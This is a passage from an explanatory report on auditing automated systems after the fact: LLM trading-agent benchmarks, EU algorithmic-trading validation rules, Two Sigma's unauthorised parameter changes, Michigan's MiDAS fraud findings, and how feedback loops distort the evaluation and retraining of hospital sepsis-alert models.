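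Wang then ran six language models through three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. After Wang subtracted what the models earned from their exposure to the market and to broad styles of investing, none of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain from choosing stocks. Returns alone had suggested some skill. In 2022, for example, all six models lost less on average than the 18.6% fall in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but they had kept more than half of their money out of stocks, which would have reduced anyone's losses. Chance also had a large effect, as two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

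Wang's method of scoring individual decisions is more useful for after-the-fact review. For each of 9,101 purchases and sales, Wang compared the stock's performance over the following days with that of randomly chosen stocks from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile of these random choices, and the agents averaged the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, which suggests that they sold too early.

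The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and five of the six models did favour stocks with good news. But when Wang removed the headlines in separate runs with two of the models, their returns barely changed. A reviewer who read the stated reasons would have found them sensible and probably accurate, but would have needed the runs without headlines to see that using the news had no measurable value.

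Wang's paper is a single-author preprint, and it tested small or mid-sized models, so stronger ones may do better. Its trials were also replays of past markets. In live trading, models cannot remember the outcome or see news too early, and the evidence there is more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that some agents made money in real time and often beat buying and holding, but results varied widely. One agent gained almost 40% on the cryptocurrency ether in one configuration and lost money on bitcoin, and no agent or model did best on every asset. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test, found that models' scores on conventional tests poorly predicted how well they traded.

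Wang points out that each trading day happens only once, so nobody can repeat a live test to see whether its result was luck. A firm cannot repeat its own live trading either, which is a good reason to score decisions as well as profits.

### The yearly validation

European rules add a broader annual review. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK retains a version of it. In the annual review, a firm must assess its algorithms, how it approves them and its plans for keeping the business running in an emergency. Risk-management staff write a validation report with help from technical colleagues. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must then fix the deficiencies it describes.

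The assessment includes stress tests, in which the firm checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they handled in the previous six months. These tests are more demanding than Knight's early reviews, but they would not reveal what happens when an algorithm malfunctions at normal volumes.

RTS 6 also requires records that make later review possible. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must be able to identify who made the change and when, who approved it, and what it did. A person chosen by senior management must review each such change before it reaches the live system.

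The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, examined how ten firms that trade with their own money were meeting these requirements, and published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* in August 2025. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas. They found that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before a trade.

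The better firms had practices that make after-the-fact review more effective. Many kept a detailed inventory of what each algorithm was supposed to do, which a reviewer can compare with what it did. Some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others reopened a random sample of closed alerts about possible market abuse to check whether the first investigator had been right, which also shows how many problems reviewers miss.

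At other firms, the self-assessment skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff. Some compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it. Some firms had not written down what counted as a material change, and some that bought algorithms from outside suppliers did not properly understand how the suppliers had developed them. Sometimes a few employees had to investigate a large volume of alerts. The FCA also wanted firms to correct known deficiencies more efficiently. It reports its findings in words such as "some" and "many", without counts, so they do not show how common each weakness was, even among these ten firms.

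Regulators have begun to explain how these rules apply to AI. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. ESMA (2026) said it covered the subject because AI use is growing. Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI explicitly, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the yearly self-assessment.

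Another law firm's summary, Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also describes how a series of small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, a particular risk for models that engineers update often. Suppose a firm reviews only updates that alter more than 5% of an algorithm's orders. Six updates that each alter a different 4% would pass without review, although together they alter 24%. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous one. The second update would then trigger a review.

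### What profits concealed at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses computer models to manage clients' money. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against it over weaknesses in its controls on those models. A trading model's parameters are stored numbers that govern its behaviour, such as how much weight it gives to a particular signal. According to the SEC, staff knew of weaknesses in the controls on access to the parameters of live models. An employee then changed parameters without authorisation, and the firm did not discover it for well over a year. Some clients gained from the altered models and others lost.

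A review of profits was poorly suited to finding this. In Wang's runs, the return left after allowing for market and style exposure had a typical standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. The error shrinks with the square root of time, so if an unauthorised change cost a fund 2% a year, the loss would take about 52 years to reach twice the error. Wang's agents held at most ten stocks, and a large fund with thousands of positions would have much steadier returns. Even if its error after one year were only 2 points, the same loss would take four years to reach twice the error.

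Some clients' gains made discovery even less likely. Investors seldom complain about unexpected profits, and a manager who looks only at the firm's total will see gains in some funds offset losses in others. The fault was the same whether a fund gained or lost, because the models were trading in a way that nobody with the authority to do so had approved.

A review of the decision method would instead have compared each live model with the version the firm had approved. If the approved weight on a signal is 0.30 and the live model is using 0.05, something is wrong whether the fund is up or down. A program can compare every live parameter with its approved value overnight and report each difference that has no matching approval. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the market should have done, and detection takes about a day instead of more than a year.

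This check needs a record of approved changes, like the one RTS 6 requires, and a reference copy of the parameters that people with access to the live models cannot edit. Otherwise an employee could alter both the live parameters and the reference copy.

Reviewers can also replay past decisions by feeding logged market data into the approved version of a model and checking whether it produces the orders that the live version sent. Wang did something similar with the benchmark, replaying the recorded replies from all 91 runs and recovering every trade. At a trading firm, a mismatch would reveal an unauthorised change even if someone had made it outside the parameter store, for instance in the code. If the model makes random choices, the firm must have logged those too for the replay to work.

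Neither check can show that the approved model is good. If managers had approved a poor parameter, the live and reference values would match and the replay would produce the same bad orders. To find that fault, reviewers would need slower methods, such as scoring decisions against alternatives, as Wang did, or testing whether the model accounts for the risks that drive its results, as banks do for their trading desks.

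At Two Sigma, however, staff already knew of the weakness in the access controls, so the firm would have learned little from another review of who could change the parameters. Someone needed the authority to restrict that access and a deadline for doing it.

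## Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays weekly benefits to people who have lost their jobs. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse recipients of fraud, fine them and collect the money, often without an employee judging the case. The agency later re-examined 62,784 of these fraud findings and reversed about 70%. Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings, so none had gone to a hearing, which is how wrong benefit decisions are normally found.

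### From a mismatch to a fine

MiDAS applied "logic trees", fixed branching rules that the agency wrote and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused. MiDAS compared what recipients had told the agency with employers' records and flagged discrepancies, such as undeclared wages. Staff could also open a case, for instance when an employer claimed that a recipient had quit.

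Some discrepancies came from the way the agency calculated weekly earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but recipients claimed benefits by the week, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven, this method would assign him $500 for each of the 13 weeks. He would appear to have hidden $500 in every week he was out of work. For Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs, the agency listed earnings of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

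After flagging a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the person had knowingly misled it. Some of the choices also led to a fraud finding, even if the person indicated elsewhere that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, which is the difference between fraud and error.

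An older version of the questionnaire had warned people that failing to respond would result in a finding of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended clearer wording, but the new form left out the warning.

People often had ordinary reasons for not answering. Patti Jo Cahoo, another plaintiff, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and e-mailed her to check it. By then she was no longer seeking benefits, and she admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's e-mails. A year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times as much.

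The law set penalties at two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size. In its notices, the agency gave people 30 days to appeal but did not mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. If a person did not appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the tax authorities divert the person's refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

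### Why appeals missed most of the errors

Appeals went to administrative law judges, who hear disputes about government agencies' decisions. The state auditor found that judges affirmed 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

These reversals should have alarmed the agency, but judges also affirmed only 21% of its decisions in appeals that did not involve fraud. The agency later said that people often bring new facts to a hearing, so officials could take the reversals as a sign that hearings were working. That doesn't excuse the original fraud findings, because MiDAS made them without those facts.

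Appeals also gave no direct information about people who did not appeal. Judges resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. To appeal, a person had to learn of the finding, understand it and usually respond within 30 days. Many people were falsely found to have committed fraud because they never opened their online accounts and so missed the questionnaire. They then missed the notice telling them they could appeal.

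The small number of appeals therefore did not mean that people accepted the findings. The agency later reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that MiDAS had made by itself. If staff had picked 20 of these at random and investigated them properly, they would probably have found about 17 wrong.

The agency also had evidence in its returned mail. Kristen Mendyk, a third plaintiff, had moved, and the post office returned several letters that the agency sent to her old address between December 2014 and October 2016. One of them contained the agency's reconsidered decision in her case. The agency did nothing to check that she knew about the findings.

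The agency could take someone's money even after a prompt appeal. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not consider what he had submitted until that September, when it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and withdrew the finding.

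### Twenty-two months to a halt

By 2015 several groups had seen parts of the problem. The auditor found that the backlog of appeals of all kinds had passed 26,000 by April. FOX 17, a local television station, was interviewing people who said the agency had falsely accused them. Lawyers brought a federal class action that year over notices that people had never seen in their online accounts (Associated Press, 2017).

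The agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in August 2015, about 22 months after it began. It is unclear which of these warnings prompted the decision. The state auditor's two main reports came later, in February and April 2016, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018). However, the district court refers to an auditor's report from June 2015. The April report found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

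After the agency turned off the automatic decisions, it kept collecting on old ones. It took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, which was nearly a year after the shutdown. In January 2017, some 17 months after the shutdown, the Associated Press reported that a federal judge had halted collection until staff reviewed each case individually.

An organisation that measures its response time only by detection delay can easily miss this delay. Knight Capital's losses stopped growing once it had closed its unwanted positions, but in Michigan a finding from 2014 could still cost someone a tax refund in 2016. The agency therefore needed to suspend collection as soon as it had reason to doubt the findings.

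### Deciding the cases again

The agency first reviewed findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement. In December 2016 it announced that it had reviewed 22,427 of them and overturned 93%, as FOX 17 reported in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the agency worked with the US Department of Labor on this review, and fraud findings from the period totaled 53,633.

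Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the agency to review the rest. In January 2017 it agreed to re-examine cases in which its staff had played some part. It published a partial count in May and final results in August:

| Announced | Type of finding | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Some staff involvement, partial count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
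| August 2017 | Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% reversal rate is therefore an early result. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's final statement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gives a rate of 85% for a larger number of computer decisions. If the August totals include the December cases, the agency reversed about 57% of the cases it reviewed after December, or roughly 23,000 findings. More than half of the wrongful findings would have stood if the agency had stopped its review in December.

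Reviewers asked whether the person had been overpaid and, if so, whether the person had tried to commit fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not tried to commit fraud. The reversal rates therefore measure how often the agency was wrong about fraud, not how often people were entitled to all the benefits they received.

The agency was largely reviewing its own decisions, and it had reasons to err in either direction. Each reversal could require a refund, but Congress, the courts and the press were also pressing the agency to show that it was correcting its mistakes. Its published results don't show how often two reviewers would have agreed on the same case, so the precise rates deserve some caution. A few errors of judgement would not change the main result. If one in ten of the 85% had been reversed wrongly, MiDAS would still have been wrong in more than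 three-quarters of the cases it decided alone.

Reviewers also found a cause that earlier staff could have investigated. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals in its partial count involved averaged quarterly wages.

Missing data may have been another cause. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried by Government Technology, found that a fault in importing data left MiDAS without information the agency already held. A man named Kester had reported that he quit his job in August 2013, less than two months before MiDAS started, but he still received an automated accusation of fraud. At his hearing, the agency's representative conceded that Kester had reported this correctly and had not committed fraud. Wanda Stokes, who ran the agency's parent department,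 would not say whether the software was faulty or the state had used it improperly.

### What the investigators changed

The final figures do not establish that human involvement cut the error rate from 85% to 44%, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases it referred to them may have contained stronger evidence of fraud, in which case fewer findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had added nothing.

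Investigators also had more information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says these cases included contact with the claimant. If that contact caused the improvement, a better questionnaire might have achieved some of it, and an employee who approved findings without speaking to anyone might have achieved none.

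Appeals could also have distorted the comparison. People who had spoken to an investigator were more likely to know about the accusation, and those who were innocent had good reason to appeal. The review covered only people who had not appealed, so it would have missed these cases and made the investigators look more accurate than they were. But this effect is too small to explain the gap. Even if investigators had handled all 4,955 appealed cases and been wrong every time, the error rate for investigated cases would have been 54%.

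The division between the groups was unclear. In May 2017 the agency said that about 28,000 cases had some staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, and it didn't explain the difference. Its logs recorded who had carried out each step and marked automatic steps with the word "batch". In Mendyk's case, "batch" appeared beside decisions made in seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet an agency witness testified that an examiner had made them. An employee had opened the cases, but the log contains little evidence that anyone had judged them.

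Staff could also reproduce the computer's mistakes, because they used the same logic trees. In Michelle Davison's case, for example, employees' names appear beside almost every step in the log. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a notice sent there came back undelivered. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it never sent the questionnaire again, and in January it found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

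CSG had proposed instead that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. This would have put a human in the loop, but agreeing with the computer would have been easier than disagreeing, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh.

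Involving staff was not enough to make the findings reliable, since the agency itself later judged about 9,900 of the investigated cases to be wrong. Investigators who had to treat a claimant's failure to respond as fraud, as the system did, had little opportunity to correct its errors. The figures do not, however, show how much the investigators improved the decisions.

### Refunds, lawsuits and responsibility

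By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state had dropped criminal charges the month before. Far fewer people received refunds than had findings reversed. After the first 22,427 reviews, the agency reversed 20,965 findings but was refunding only 2,571 people, an average of about $2,100 each. Many of the others had presumably paid nothing yet, or still owed benefits they had received in error.

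Refunds did not compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Bauserman sued the state in September 2015, seeking damages among other remedies, and later added two more claimants, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams. The agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit ran from the date the agency first took a person's property, so Bauserman's and Broe's claims could proceed but Williams's could not.

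In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy existed. Two dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test for awarding damages and thought this case did not meet it. The court had to assume for this ruling that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the agency had violated their rights. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000.

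The parties then settled. The claimants' lawyer said the agreement accounted for the money class members had lost, but the 2019 ruling on deadlines had reduced the number of people who could receive a payment. Compensation therefore depended partly on how soon someone had gone to court, even though many people complained that the agency had not told them what it was doing.

Some consequences were hard to reverse with money. Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole all filed for bankruptcy in 2016 and listed the agency's demands among their debts. The court record does not establish that those demands caused the bankruptcies, and not every accusation was baseless. Mendyk and Cole admitted fraud in agreements with the agency in 2017, although Mendyk maintained in the lawsuit that she had misreported her wages by mistake. But in January 2017, a month before it issued a new decision in Cahoo's case, the agency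 was still using its fraud finding to oppose cancelling her debt.

The lawsuit by Cahoo and others also tried to hold individuals and companies responsible. In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Justia, 2023). The split court sharply criticised the system but spared its leaders a jury trial (Ferguson, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, 2023).

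The contractors blamed the agency. FAST argued that it had built what the state told it to build, and CSG argued that it had no power to set policy. Agency witnesses agreed that the agency controlled the logic trees and the wording of its letters. The district court still refused to dismiss the case against the two companies. It found that the plaintiffs' injuries were "fairly traceable" to both, which is a lower standard than liability requires. FAST had configured almost all of the system, while CSG had managed the project and monitored its performance.

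### What replaced the automatic findings

Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. A settlement in the federal class action made this practice binding in 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer. The agency created an investigations division and began rewriting its letters. Bridge Michigan reported that in 2019 the governor appointed Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had helped expose the false findings, to direct the agency.

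The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using MiDAS for other work. In December 2023, the state auditor reported that the agency had programmed the software incorrectly and had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditor estimated that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties. The agency partly agreed in its response, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), but said that the shortcomings dated from more than three years earlier, during the pandemic. Appeals would not have revealed this error, because people don't appeal penalties for being too low.

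The agency had already awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract in November 2022 to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported. By October 2026 there appeared to be no published review of how the replacement handles suspected fraud. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General lists a February 2026 audit of the agency's administration fund, but a fund audit would not test whether the new software correctly identifies fraud.

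## Hospital sepsis alerts and the danger of retraining on a model's own effects

Michigan's unemployment agency could decide its old cases again because the facts in them had not changed. Hospitals often have a harder time reviewing a program's predictions. If the program warns that a patient is about to fall seriously ill and doctors treat the patient in time, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. The record shows a patient who stayed well, and retraining on such records can make the program worse.

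Much of the evidence concerns programs that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis in the US each year and cites research associating each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

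### The original model and its first outside tests

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software for hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Staff decide whether to treat the patient, but when the model misses a patient, they have no alert to question. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

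Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test in 2021. They went back through 38,455 stays at the university's own health system between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. With the threshold at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 |
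| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Reviewers summarise such a table with a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that the model does not flag, here 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

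All three depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63.

The model also added little to what staff already knew. Only 183 of its 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

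Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later tests were closer to Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied greatly between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

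The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may partly explain the weak results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion and then seem to have predicted the illness. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that tested this by counting only the scores from before treatment began. The original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

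### What Epic changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaced the original formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and trained the model on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can fine-tune version 2 on data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model, version 2, on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems. Version 2 sent the live alerts while the original model ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The AUROC of version 2 ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and version 2 did better at every site.

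False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, version 2 flagged about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

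Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, on 198,494 encounters. Staff could not see the scores, so the model could not affect anyone's treatment. The AUROC was 0.89. They conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before staff recognised sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before staff ordered a lactic acid test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Version 2 therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the original did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

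The improvement has not reached every hospital. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, almost three years after version 2 came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running it and more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

It is also uncertain whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit, in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the original model. However, staff who look harder for sepsis may also find milder cases, whose patients would have been more likely to survive anyway.

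### What reviewers count

The results above depend on what a reviewer counts as sepsis. There is no single test for it, so researchers infer it from records of laboratory results, symptoms and treatment. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and the same scores:

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
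| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The number of cases varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the definition. A hospital that changed definitions between two reviews could therefore report a large change in accuracy even if the model, the patients and the care stayed the same.

Reviewers must also decide whether to count patients or predictions. During a four-day stay, the model produces 384 scores. Most studies keep only the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. But nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, and an alert on Monday is of little use if sepsis begins on Thursday.

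*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Counted by patient, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for each true one. Counted by prediction, with eight hours for sepsis to appear, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The researchers also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUROC then fell to 0.53, because early false alerts muted later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

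The 0.62 figure is probably near the low end. The hospitals had not fine-tuned the model, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged its accuracy hour by hour, which leaves out the benefit of giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues counted predictions in other ways. The first group found 0.75 to 0.85 for predictions over the next 12 hours, and the second found 0.84 over the next eight. Every study that measured accuracy both by prediction and by patient found it lower by prediction.

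Calibration is separate from ranking. A model is well calibrated if, among 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 fall ill. Doubling every predicted risk would make the risks wrong without changing the ranking or the AUROC. Epic's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated them as probabilities, predicted and actual risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average, which is a large error when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis.

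Accuracy can also drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists the reasons: patients get older, treatments and standards of care change, and hospitals alter how they measure and record things. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC weekly for five and a half months and found no drift, but changes like these can take years.

Some outcomes are known too late to give prompt warning that a model is getting worse. For a model that predicts 30-day patient survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival, which would reveal problems 25 days sooner. The earlier outcome serves only as a warning sign, because a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

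### How successful treatment spoils the data

All these measures compare a prediction with an outcome, on the assumption that the prediction did not change the outcome. But a hospital alert is meant to change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the alert looks like a false alarm.

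Suppose such a model scores 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. Without further treatment, 300 of the flagged patients would fall ill, and so would 200 of the other 9,000. Doctors treat all 1,000 flagged patients and prevent half of the 300 illnesses. The hospital's records now differ from what would have happened without the alerts:

| Measure | Without the alerts | In the hospital's records |
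|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Sensitivity | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 350 (43%) |
| Specificity | 8,800 of 9,500 (92.6%) | 8,800 of 9,650 (91.2%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 8,800 of 9,000 (97.8%) | 8,800 of 9,000 (97.8%) |

The model is as good as before, but a reviewer would conclude that its alerts had become half as reliable. The reviewer's error grows as treatment improves. If doctors prevented 90% of the illnesses, only 3% of flagged patients would fall ill, and the hospital might abandon a model that was preventing 270 illnesses.

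Retraining builds this measurement error into the model. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it will estimate these patients' risk at 15%, because that is how often such patients fell ill. If the hospital sends alerts at 20%, the retrained model will no longer flag them. Doctors will stop treating them early, and 300 will fall ill instead of 150. If the engineers then retrain on those records, the estimated risk will return to 30% and the alerts will resume. The hospital could alternate between a useful version and a harmful one, each of which would match the data it was trained on.

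The 15% is correct, but doctors are likely to misread it. As *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains, doctors take a risk score to mean the risk under ordinary care, before anyone acts on a score. After retraining, it means the risk for a patient whose doctor has already seen the old score and responded. If a doctor sees 15% and decides not to treat, the patient's risk is higher than 15%, because the score was low as a result of treatment.

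*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for fitting a new model to recent data without accounting for the old model's influence on that data. The same problem can arise wherever a system's output shapes the data for its next version, as when developers train a chatbot on users' reactions to its replies.

Feedback can also make a bad prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so the hospital does not offer the machine and the patient dies. After being retrained on such deaths, the model gives the next transplant patient no chance. A reviewer would find the model increasingly accurate, even if better equipment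 could by then have saved some of these patients.

With sepsis, the bias can run in either direction, because common definitions depend partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient with failing organs would then be counted as a sepsis case when they might not have been otherwise. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Early treatment that prevented organ damage would make it look less accurate.

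Wong and colleagues considered the first effect and gave two reasons to think it was small. The rate of recorded sepsis had not changed significantly since version 2 went live, and the hospitals had used alerts from the original model before, so staff did not have to change how they worked. Both points are reasonable, but the rate could also have stayed steady because alerts added some recorded cases while treatment prevented others.

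### What simulations of retraining found

In 2023, Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues estimated the damage by simulating the use of prediction models with records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems (HealthDay, 2023). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations.

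When the simulated hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. After a 39% loss, a model that had correctly cleared 800 of 1,000 low-risk patients would clear only about 490, and false alarms would rise from 200 to about 510.

The other two situations involved a second model, which predicted acute kidney injury. If the hospital had used the kidney model before it built the mortality model, the mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. If it used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. When doctors treat a patient because of a kidney alert, the treatment may also prevent the patient's death, and the mortality model's prediction then appears wrong even if nobody looked at it. A team that logs only its own model's alerts cannot detect this. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the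 impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* concludes that hospitals need to track which patients any model's predictions have affected.

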